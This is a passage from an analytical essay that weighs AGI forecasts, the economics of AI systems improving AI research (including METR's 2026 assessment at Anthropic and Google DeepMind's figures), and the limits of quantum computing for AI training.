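AI has advanced furthest in mathematics. According to Todd, the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems whose answers its makers already know, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. OpenAI announced its solution to the Millennium Prize problem that month, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. In November Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the leading models superhuman at mathematics.

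These results disprove the idea that language models can only repeat what people have already written. They are weaker evidence of how soon AI will do everything else. A computer can often check whether a proof is right, so a model can try many approaches and throw away the failures. There is no such check for a marketing plan or a difficult conversation with an employee. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives an example from AI research, where GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

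A high score on single questions can also hide unreliability. Suppose a model answers 97% of easy questions correctly and its mistakes are random. Its chance of getting five in a row right is 0.97⁵, or about 86%. At the same error rate per step, it would have only a 22% chance of completing a fifty-step job without a mistake. Agents can catch some of their own mistakes, so the real figure may be higher, but this helps explain how a system that contributes to a famous proof can still be unreliable at routine work.

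The ARC-AGI-2 test was much easier for people than for machines when it came out, but that may change. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2025, members of the public averaged about 60% and the leading models scored below 10%. In 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the highest AI score before the end of the year to be about 91%, according to another page copied by Longterm Wiki.

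Whether AGI exists in December 2026 therefore depends on whether it is judged by the best a model can do or by what it does reliably. A reasonable person could say that AGI exists under the Cybernews definition, but it clearly does not under the Forecasting Research Institute's.

### The record of past forecasts

People have been predicting thinking machines for about seventy years, and the early predictions were much too optimistic. In 1957 the economist Herbert Simon and his colleague Allen Newell said that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In a paper that same year, Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as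 expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years, though Minsky later said he had been misquoted. Vinge was more careful, and his range still has four years to run.

Later forecasters made the same mistake about particular jobs. In *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, Marcus recalls that in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, and that in 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million robotaxis within about a year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The five are not a fair sample, because they were chosen for the attention they attracted. One of the misses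 was also more late than wrong. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies.

Todd's review finds that most forecasters have underestimated AI progress since early 2025. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have forecast well. Todd reports that he also underestimated progress. In August 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but AI came close to 97% more than three years early. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

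Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. In 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 20% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a highly complex mathematical problem by 2030 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's progress in mathematics correctly. He made his prediction in July 2025, and Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

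The two kinds of error follow a rough pattern. Simon, Minsky and Hinton predicted dates that were too early for machines to replace a whole person or profession, while Todd and the panel predicted dates that were too late for scores on defined tests. Most of the panel also correctly expected little effect on employment and the economy as a whole by now. So a high test score is weak evidence that a job will soon disappear, and the job's continued existence is weak evidence that the next test will take long. Because the predictions were about different things, their errors don't cancel out or show that the truth lies in the middle.

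Nobody has a good record of forecasting as far ahead as AGI forecasts require. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. But 2047 is more than 7,000 days away. AI forecasters don't help much either. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, for the first time, but its questions covered a single season.

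The sensible response is to widen the forecast range without shifting the date, because the record doesn't show which way to move it. Kokotajlo's group accepts this in principle. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says the group "certainly cannot confidently predict a specific year" and complains that newspapers have reported otherwise. Lifland's median moved from 2030 to 2027 within a few months, so he cannot treat either year as settled.

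The first premise is therefore too strong as people usually state it. AGI within a few years is a serious possibility, but nobody can establish that it will happen. The later median forecasts don't guarantee that AGI is decades away, either. The experts whose median forecast is 2050 also give roughly a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039, under one of the strictest definitions in use. They answered in the spring, before most of the year's mathematical results.

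## Whether AI that improves AI would run away

Even if AGI arrived next year, superintelligence would not necessarily follow soon. Premise 2 of the no-escape claim is that AI able to do AI research will improve itself faster and faster and quickly become far more capable than people. Good argued for this in 1965 with hardly any numbers. Researchers can now put numbers on parts of the argument, and since November 2026 some of those numbers have come from inside a leading AI company.

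### The weak step in Good's argument

Good argued that a machine able to design a better machine would lead to a series of ever better ones, and that the series would lead to intelligence far beyond the human level. The last step is the weak one, because an endless series of improvements can add up to very little. Suppose each machine designs a successor that is 10% more able than itself. After fifty rounds, the latest machine is about 117 times as able as the first. Suppose instead that the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good said, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

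The philosopher David Chalmers made the missing assumption explicit in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI" for a machine at human level, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, AI will lead to AI+, and AI+ will lead to AI++. He supports the last premise with what he calls a proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The argument depends on this thesis, which rules out the shrinking gains in the example above. Chalmers thought the thesis plausible but did not claim to have proved it.

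He also has a partial answer to Riemer and Peter's objection that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. The argument requires only some ability, such as skill at designing AI, that helps to produce more of itself and tends to bring other important abilities with it.

Chalmers is more cautious about timing than most people who use the argument. He uses "soon after" to mean within decades. He also qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", where defeaters include disasters, a lack of interest in going further, and deliberate prevention. His version therefore allows for a slow rise to superintelligence and for people stopping it.

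### Growth that has a bend and growth that does not

Let *A* be the ability of AI systems at AI research, starting at 1. If ability grows in proportion to its present level, then

dA/dt = A, which gives A = eᵗ.

This is exponential growth. *A* doubles every 0.69 units of time forever, but it stays finite at any date. No point on the curve is special, which is why Anil Seth objects when people say the world has reached the bend.

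His objection doesn't apply to every kind of growth. Suppose each piece of research raises ability by a fixed percentage, and abler AI also gets through more research in the same time. Then *A* enters twice:

dA/dt = A², which gives A = 1/(1 − t).

Ability reaches 2 at t = ½, 4 at t = ¾ and 8 at t = ⅞. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and at t = 1 the formula gives infinity, so this curve does have a singularity in the mathematical sense. Anyone who says the singularity is near therefore needs evidence that growth is faster than exponential. Rapid progress isn't enough, because exponential growth is also rapid.

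Economists who study research describe both cases, and everything between, with a number, *r*, that measures the returns to research. It is the number of times AI ability doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If *r* is 1.2, doubling all past research yields 1.2 doublings of ability.

Now let AI do all the research, at a speed proportional to its ability. To double ability, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling requires the same factor again, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research. But the AI doing that research is now twice as able and needs only half as long for a given amount. Each doubling therefore takes

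2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the results are as follows.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 29 months | 148 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 months | 38 months |

Ten doublings, which multiply ability by about a thousand, take a little over three years when *r* is 1.2 and more than twelve years when it is 0.8. AI is improving AI in both cases, so a feedback loop alone doesn't establish premise 2. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* takes a similar approach, starting with the conditions under which a positive feedback loop makes growth accelerate.

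When *r* is 1.2, the doubling times also have a finite sum. The first doubling takes six months, the second 5.3 and the third 4.8, and an unlimited number would take 6 ÷ (1 − 0.891), or about 55 months. The first twenty, which would make AI a million times as able, would take about 50 of those months, and all the others would have to fit into the last five and a half. The fifty-third would take about eleven hours.

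No real system can do this. A training run takes weeks or months, chips perform a finite number of operations a second, and every task requires some minimum number of steps. As researchers approach such limits, further gains become harder to find and *r* falls below 1. A value above 1 therefore means that progress speeds up for a time. How far progress goes depends on how much room for improvement is left when the loop starts.

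### Harder ideas, scarce chips and slow steps

The best-known evidence of diminishing returns comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. This is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it looks, though people often cite it for that purpose. An 18-fold increase is a little over four doublings of research effort, and transistor counts doubled about twenty times in the same period, so *r* was roughly 5. Although ideas became much harder to find, the returns would still have been high enough for a runaway loop if chips had been able to design chips. For the productivity of the American economy as a whole, the same kind of calculation gives an *r* well below 1. Because returns differ so much between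 fields, only evidence about AI research can show which case it resembles.

AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. If a laboratory has enough computing power for a hundred experiments a month, it can't run a thousand by having ten times as many researchers, though they can choose the hundred more carefully. It can buy more chips, but the supply grows only as fast as factories can make them. Gawdat expects quantum computers to remove this limit.

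In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how much this matters, using data from four AI companies. On one set of assumptions, they found that researchers and computing power could largely replace each other. When they accounted for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models, they found that the two had to grow together. If so, large numbers of automated researchers would soon run short of chips. They could not tell from the data which version was right.

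Other steps may stay slow whatever the supply of chips. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI makes 90 of them go 100 times faster. Those 90 hours shrink to 0.9, but the other 10 remain, so the project takes 10.9 hours. It goes about 9.2 times faster:

1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/100) ≈ 9.2

Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would go only ten times faster. But the maximum speedup rises as AI takes over more of the work. If AI made 99 of the 100 hours go 100 times faster, the project would go about 50 times faster. The calculation therefore doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. The disagreement is over the last few per cent of the work, where Narayanan expects people to remain necessary and Wang expects AI to take over.

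The sum also depends on people continuing to do the same mix of work, which they seldom do when part of it becomes faster. In July, METR (2026) found two kinds of explanation for Anthropic's researchers producing eight times as much code. AI might have made coding only moderately faster, and extra code was valuable enough that researchers wrote a lot more of it. Or AI might have made coding at least 23 times faster, but extra code was worth little without more of everything else, so researchers spent the saved time on other work. Both explanations fit the same number of lines, so we can't tell from the line count how much faster the research as a whole is going.

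### Estimates of r for AI

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) is the most detailed attempt to put these pieces together. Its model starts when AI can do all AI research and keeps the number of chips fixed, so any gains must come from better software. Forethought assumed that *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle, which makes the chance that progress accelerates about 60%. It also assumed that full automation would at first speed up progress by a factor of 2 to 32, and that software could become between a million and ten thousand trillion times more efficient before reaching its limits.

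Running the model many times with values drawn from these ranges gave about a 60% chance that at least three years of progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years would. The chances of fitting the same amounts of progress into four months were about 40% and 10%.

These results don't all depend on *r* being above 1. If automation made research sixteen times faster overnight, several years of progress could fit into the first year even if each later doubling took longer than the last. Such a burst would be dangerous for anyone who had to respond to it, but it would fade, and premise 2 requires it to continue until superintelligence. On Forethought's figures, once AI can do all the research, a burst is more likely than not, and a leap of ten or more years in one year has a less than even but still serious chance.

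*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay from Epoch AI, attributes the disagreement among experts to a lack of strong evidence and argues that studies so far have used flawed data and models. Estimating *r* requires knowing how much research went into AI software and how much more efficient the software became, but AI companies publish little about either. The standard model also treats research as a single input, so it doesn't address whether researchers can do without more chips. These problems justify the width of Forethought's range for *r*. At the lower end, the loop soon weakens, while at the upper end, each doubling takes about 0.6 times as long as the last.

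Other analysts reach much lower figures. Ramez Naam, in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger than current data suggest just to sustain itself. On the simplest reading, each gain in AI ability now leads to a further gain only a tenth to a fifth as large, and so on. The loop would then add roughly 11 to 25% to the progress that would happen without it.

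Naam expects AI to become superhuman. He thinks it already is in some areas where a machine can generate endless practice material and check every answer, such as chess, formal mathematics and parts of programming. He doubts that superhuman performance will spread to everything else without a major conceptual breakthrough, because the models need far more training data than people do and don't learn reliably from experience. But he also says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

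### What METR found at Anthropic

Until autumn 2026, outsiders had to estimate the effect of AI on AI research mostly from published models and companies' own statements. METR then worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

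METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. METR based the published part of its case on an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025, the index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

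The estimate depends on choices that other analysts might make differently. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 with other methods, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two more reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, on which AI may be improving unusually fast, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast by comparison.

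With the newest unreleased models included, the data no longer fit a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. Someone who looked only at released models could read the data that way, as Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is short for recursive self-improvement). METR's staff were evidently not setting out to confirm what they already believed, since Zvi reports that they had not expected substantial acceleration. Zvi adds that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

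It is harder to tell how much of the speed-up AI caused. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the reason. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other causes had played a large part in late 2025. If 80% is right and Anthropic's overall pace is 1.9 times its old one, its pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one.

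Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures, estimating in informal polls in October that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and its own earlier experiment gives one reason to do so. In the first half of 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reports that the programmers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had lengthened it by 19%. The experiment used tools from early 2025, so the result doesn't show what AI can do now, but people may still be poor judges of their own speed.

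In this case, though, there is an argument that a very high figure could be right. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses the doubling in the overall pace of AI progress to estimate how much software progress sped up. AI progress comes from better software and more computing power. If each had supplied half of the old pace, and computing power kept growing as before, software progress would have to triple for the total to double. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

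Software progress in turn needs both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In the simple model that Cotra uses, the two are equally important, and progress depends on the square root of each:

software progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Making software progress two to three times as fast with the same computing power takes four to nine times as much labour, because the labour needed rises with the square of the speedup. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra estimates the total at about ten times, close to what the staff reported. She compares it to every researcher at Anthropic living through ten days for each day that passes outside.

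If so, the limits on acceleration are already strong, since AI has to multiply labour about tenfold to double the pace of progress. But Cotra also argues that if better AI models keep multiplying researchers' labour, the acceleration could compound, and a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Both parts of her argument use the same model of progress, and the outcome depends on whether AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining ideas, which is again whether *r* is above 1. The doubling alone doesn't answer that.

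METR looked for obstacles in algorithms, training, experiments and data that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, and saw no evidence of significant ones. It was not confident in this conclusion, because its view changed several times as it received more detailed information.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's assessment. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but Anthropic also has a commercial one, which McCandlish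 acknowledged. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

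In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November it said in an amended version of the same filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Cotra, reading METR's figures, thought the company had already met the threshold on observed progress.

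The expectation is a forecast by people who know the unreleased models well, so it deserves some weight, but it isn't a measurement. The threshold also isn't a test for an intelligence explosion, because a company would meet it if its progress doubled in speed and never sped up again. Anthropic wrote earlier in the year, in *When AI builds itself*, that fully autonomous self-improvement was "not inevitable", though it could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

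### Google DeepMind's figures

Google DeepMind looked for the same effect and saw no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish, according to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October. iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026) summarises the findings. The company rated the risk from such acceleration as low for now. AI wrote more than 75% of its production code, but staff handed over only 11.9% of code changes entirely to an AI agent in September, up from 7.5% in April. The remaining 88% or so still needed a person's contribution. People also remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training runs went wrong.

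This is close to what we would expect from the bottleneck calculation. AI can write most of the code without speeding up the whole process very much if the remaining work is slow.

But the figures are less negative than the conclusion. Google DeepMind tracks its models with an index built from 92 tests. After 1 April 2026 the index rose by 0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091 before, an increase of about 30%. The difference was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it. But with only about half a year of data, a real speed-up of that size would be easy to miss, and a 1.3-fold speed-up is also the low end of what METR thought possible at Anthropic. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind put down to more investment and computing power. The company based its view of the research process as a whole on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists.

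Google's leaders have been more enthusiastic in public. In the week of Argon's public release, co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini models were already helping to create the next version of themselves. At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had succeeded Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August, said that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the models' abilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026). He also said that Google would keep people overseeing the process because of the danger of losing control.

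Kavukcuoglu's remark and the October findings may both be accurate. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) lists four new Gemini models from recent months, and at least one of them, Neon, came out in November, after the assessment. Kavukcuoglu may also have been using "self-improvement" to mean any help that AI gives its developers, as Brin seems to have done. But he was telling the Financial Times how Google had caught up with its rivals, which gave him a reason to sound confident, and neither Mathur nor Mint reports a measurement comparable to the October figures.

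The evidence from the two companies makes it likely that AI now speeds up AI research at Anthropic, but leaves open whether it does so to a similar degree at Google DeepMind. It can't be used to estimate *r*, which describes what happens when AI does the research and computing power stays fixed, because people still direct the research at both companies and computing power keeps growing. A doubling of pace could be the start of a runaway loop. It could equally be a single gain from automating the easier work, after which progress continues at the new speed or slows down again. If the pace stayed doubled, ten years of progress at the old rate would take five, but progress would not keep accelerating.

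Later measurements could help distinguish these possibilities. If METR returned to Anthropic in October 2027 and found much more capable models but a pace still about twice the old one, the growing difficulty of research would have offset most of the better models' contribution. If the pace had risen to five or six times the old one without faster growth in computing power, the case for an *r* above 1 would be much stronger. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. In the autumn, the consultancy Gladstone AI interviewed specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who expected full recursive self-improvement to begin within three to twelve months unless governments intervened to slow it.

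## What quantum computers could do for AI

A shortage of chips may hold back self-improving AI, and the first half of premise 3 is that quantum computers will remove that limit. In Gawdat's version, a quantum computer might do in a microsecond the training that now takes weeks. But each step on a quantum computer is slow, and *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), a report on a specialist workshop, considers it unlikely that quantum hardware will ever perform basic operations faster than ordinary hardware. Any speedup would therefore require an algorithm that trains an AI model in far fewer steps than ordinary chips take.

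### Many amplitudes, few answers

A trillion-parameter language model stores what it has learned in a trillion adjustable numbers, called parameters. Forty qubits have 2⁴⁰ amplitudes, or about 1.1 trillion, so in a sense they could hold all of those numbers, but they could not replace the model's memory because nobody could read the numbers back out. The mathematician Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that no measurement can extract more than *n* bits of information from *n* qubits. Forty qubits therefore yield at most forty bits, enough for five letters of text.

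Storing numbers in qubits saves little space, even if the user will read only one number and chooses which one later. The computer scientist Ashwin Nayak proved in 1999 that if a user can reliably recover any single bit out of *m* stored bits, the memory needs nearly *m* qubits. A language model has to answer questions that its developers can't foresee, so it needs a large memory of some kind.

Quantum algorithms gain their advantage through interference, which is hard to arrange because the designer has to find operations that cancel the amplitudes of the wrong answers without knowing which answers are wrong. The advantage is only in speed, since an ordinary computer could eventually get the same results, and estimates of the speedup rest partly on conjecture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Computing* points out that nobody has proved that quantum computers are superior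 in general.

### Grover's search

The most widely applicable speed-up comes from an algorithm Lov Grover published in 1996. It finds one right answer among *N* possibilities when the only way to recognise the answer is to test it.

With four possibilities, each starts with an amplitude of ½. The machine flips the sign of the right one, which gives ½, ½, ½ and −½, with an average of ¼. It then reflects each amplitude *a* about that average, replacing it with 2 × ¼ − *a*. The amplitudes of the three wrong answers become 0 and that of the right one becomes 1, so a measurement is certain to find it. This takes the quantum machine one check, while testing the answers one at a time might take three.

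When *N* is large, each round adds only about 2/√*N* to the right amplitude at first, so the search takes many rounds. The best moment to measure is after about

(π/4)√N ≈ 0.785√N

checks, and continuing beyond that makes the right amplitude shrink again. For a million possibilities, the machine needs about 785 checks instead of up to a million.

No quantum algorithm can do the same task much faster. Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996) proved in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* that the number of steps in a brute-force quantum search must grow at least as fast as √*N*. Christof Zalka then showed in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* that Grover's method gives the highest possible chance of success for any number of checks up to 0.785√*N*. An algorithm can do better only by using some structure in the problem, as the quantum algorithm for factoring does.

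Grover's algorithm reduces the number of checks in a search to roughly its square root, but a large search can still take far too long. Suppose a design involves 100 yes-or-no choices, or 2¹⁰⁰ possible designs. A chip that checks a billion designs a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm at a thousand checks a second would need about 28,000 years.

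Those two speeds are assumptions, but they also show when Grover's algorithm would pay off. The ordinary chip takes *N*/10⁹ seconds to go through every possibility, and the quantum machine takes 0.785√*N*/10³ seconds. The two times are equal when √*N* is about 785,000, at a little over ten minutes. On shorter jobs the ordinary chip wins. Adding chips moves the break-even point further away:

| Ordinary chips | Possibilities at break-even | Time at break-even |
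|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 10¹¹ | 10 minutes |
| 10,000 | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 71 days |
| 1.5 million | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 29 years |

The last row uses roughly the number of chips in the largest known AI data centre. An ordinary search finds the answer halfway through on average, which would double all the times in the table. Adding quantum machines would help less than adding chips. Zalka proved that the best way to split a quantum search among several machines is to have each one search its own part of the possibilities, so a hundred machines are only ten times faster than one.

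In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) made a similar but more detailed comparison between a single chip of the kind Nvidia sold in 2020 and a hypothetical future quantum computer with 10,000 error-corrected qubits that takes 10 microseconds per operation. They ignored several of the quantum computer's overheads and asked when it could finish a task sooner than the chip, within a limit of about two weeks. With a square-root saving like Grover's, it could do so only if each check took no more than 68 simple logical operations, a fifth of what one 16-bit multiplication needs. They considered this too few for any useful task.

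If the ordinary method needed the cube of the number of checks the quantum method needs, the allowance would rise to 45,800 multiplications per check. If it needed the fourth power, the allowance would be 2.8 million. Hoefler and colleagues therefore recommend looking for speedups larger than a square root, and they list many current ideas for quantum machine-learning training among the likely dead ends.

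A search for better AI designs would be much harder than this. Grover's algorithm checks all the candidates in superposition, so the quantum computer itself has to carry out each check. Hoefler and colleagues' imagined machine does about 10,500 multiplications a second. If each check were a full training run of 10²⁵ multiplications, which is modest for a leading model, the first check would take some 30 trillion years. Researchers could test each design with less computation, but even a test that needed a trillionth as much would take 30 years.

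### Linear algebra and the cost of loading data

The main computation in AI is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. The quantum algorithm that comes closest to this is HHL, named after Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, who introduced it in *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (2008). HHL has encouraged some very strong claims. The Quantum Insider's *The Unexaggerated Magic of Quantum* (2024) quotes a claim from the website of Qiskit, IBM's quantum software project, that HHL lets a quantum program classify big data with an exponential speed-up over classical training.

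HHL deals with equations of the form *Ax* = *b*, where *A* is a known matrix, *b* is a known list of *N* numbers, and *x* is the unknown list. It stores *b* in the amplitudes of about log₂ *N* qubits, so a billion numbers fit in 30. It then splits *b* into directions that *A* merely stretches, and divides the part in each direction by the amount of stretching. If *A* doubles the first number in a list and quadruples the second, for example, and *b* is (2, 4), the division gives *x* = (1, 1). The number of steps grows roughly as

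log(N) × s²κ²/ε.

*s* is the number of non-zero entries in each row of *A*, κ is the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest, and ε is the permitted error. A good ordinary method takes about *N* × *s*√κ × log(1/ε) steps. The quantum method replaces *N* with log(*N*), which is the important difference.

Even this saving makes up for slow hardware only when the problem is very large. If *s* = 10, κ = 10 and ε = 0.01, and we ignore the constant factors that both formulas leave out, HHL needs about 30 million steps for a billion unknowns. That takes five minutes at 10 microseconds a step, while a 2020 chip at its peak speed needs less than a thousandth of a second. For 10¹⁸ unknowns, HHL takes ten minutes and the chip about nine days. But the quantum computer also has to load *b*. Hoefler and colleagues put the data rate of their hypothetical quantum computer at a billion bits a second,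 10,000 times slower than the ordinary chip. At that rate, loading 10¹⁸ numbers of only one bit each would take about 32 years.

Aaronson, in *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*, sets out four conditions that HHL has to meet before the exponential speed-up is real:

- the machine can load *b* quickly, which usually requires that no few entries be vastly larger than the rest
- it can apply operations based on *A* quickly, for example because most of the entries are zero
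- κ is small
- the user is content with limited statistics about *x*, such as the position of a very large entry

The last condition follows from the limit on reading qubits. Finding a specific entry of *x* generally means repeating the algorithm about *N* times, which eliminates the speedup. Some problems meet the conditions. Aaronson's example is calculating how smooth objects scatter radio waves, where the computer can generate *A* and *b* from a formula and the engineer wants only a few properties of the answer.

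Running a language model doesn't look like one of those problems. A trillion parameters of 16 bits each make 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which the imagined quantum computer would take about four and a half hours to load. If the model used all its parameters for every word and had to load them each time, it would produce five or six words a day. In training, the parameters also change at every step. Each layer of the model applies a non-linear function to its numbers, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Quantum operations act linearly on amplitudes, so a quantum version would have to measure between layers or use a computationally demanding workaround.

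Many proposals avoid the loading problem by assuming a quantum random access memory, or QRAM, which would store ordinary data and let the quantum computer read many entries in superposition. Nobody has built one on a useful scale. The memory also has to be passive. Aaronson points out that if it needed a small processor for each number it stored, those processors could solve the equations very quickly without a quantum computer.

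Even with a QRAM, the exponential gain can disappear. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products from incomplete records of what customers like. It came with its own method of storing the data and seemed exponentially faster than anything an ordinary computer could do. Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate supervised by Aaronson, tried to prove that it was, but disproved it instead. Tang (2018), in *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems*, showed that the same data store lets an ordinary computer pick entries at random, with larger entries coming up more often. A small sample chosen this way gives recommendations as good as the quantum algorithm's.

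Tang's first version was far too slow to use because its running time included a quantity raised to the 24th power. But its running time, like the quantum algorithm's, barely depended on the number of customers and products, so the quantum algorithm was no longer exponentially faster. Other researchers extended the method to much of quantum linear algebra and made it faster.

*The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues, 2026) establishes a limit on how closely ordinary algorithms can match quantum ones. The difficulty of a problem is measured by a number ρ, which is larger when a matrix has many important directions instead of a few. For fixed accuracy and κ, the quantum algorithms need to access the data about ρ times, and Tang-style algorithms about ρ⁴ times. The researchers proved that in the worst case no ordinary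 algorithm with the same kind of access can do appreciably better than Tang-style algorithms. An AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, discovered the main proof.

This fourth-power saving is large enough to be useful by Hoefler and colleagues' standard, but Chakrabarti and colleagues don't count the steps needed to build the data store. In their hardest cases the matrix has about ρ⁴ entries, so just writing it into the store takes about as many steps as the ordinary algorithm needs to read it. The quantum computer would save steps overall only if people then asked many questions about the same data.

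### Trainable quantum circuits

Other researchers have tried to build quantum models that learn roughly as neural networks do, using a circuit whose operations have adjustable angles. The quantum computer runs the circuit many times. An ordinary computer then works out how a slight change in each angle would affect the error, and adjusts the angles to reduce it. Researchers can try this approach without first proving that it offers a speed-up, and most of today's AI succeeded without such a proof.

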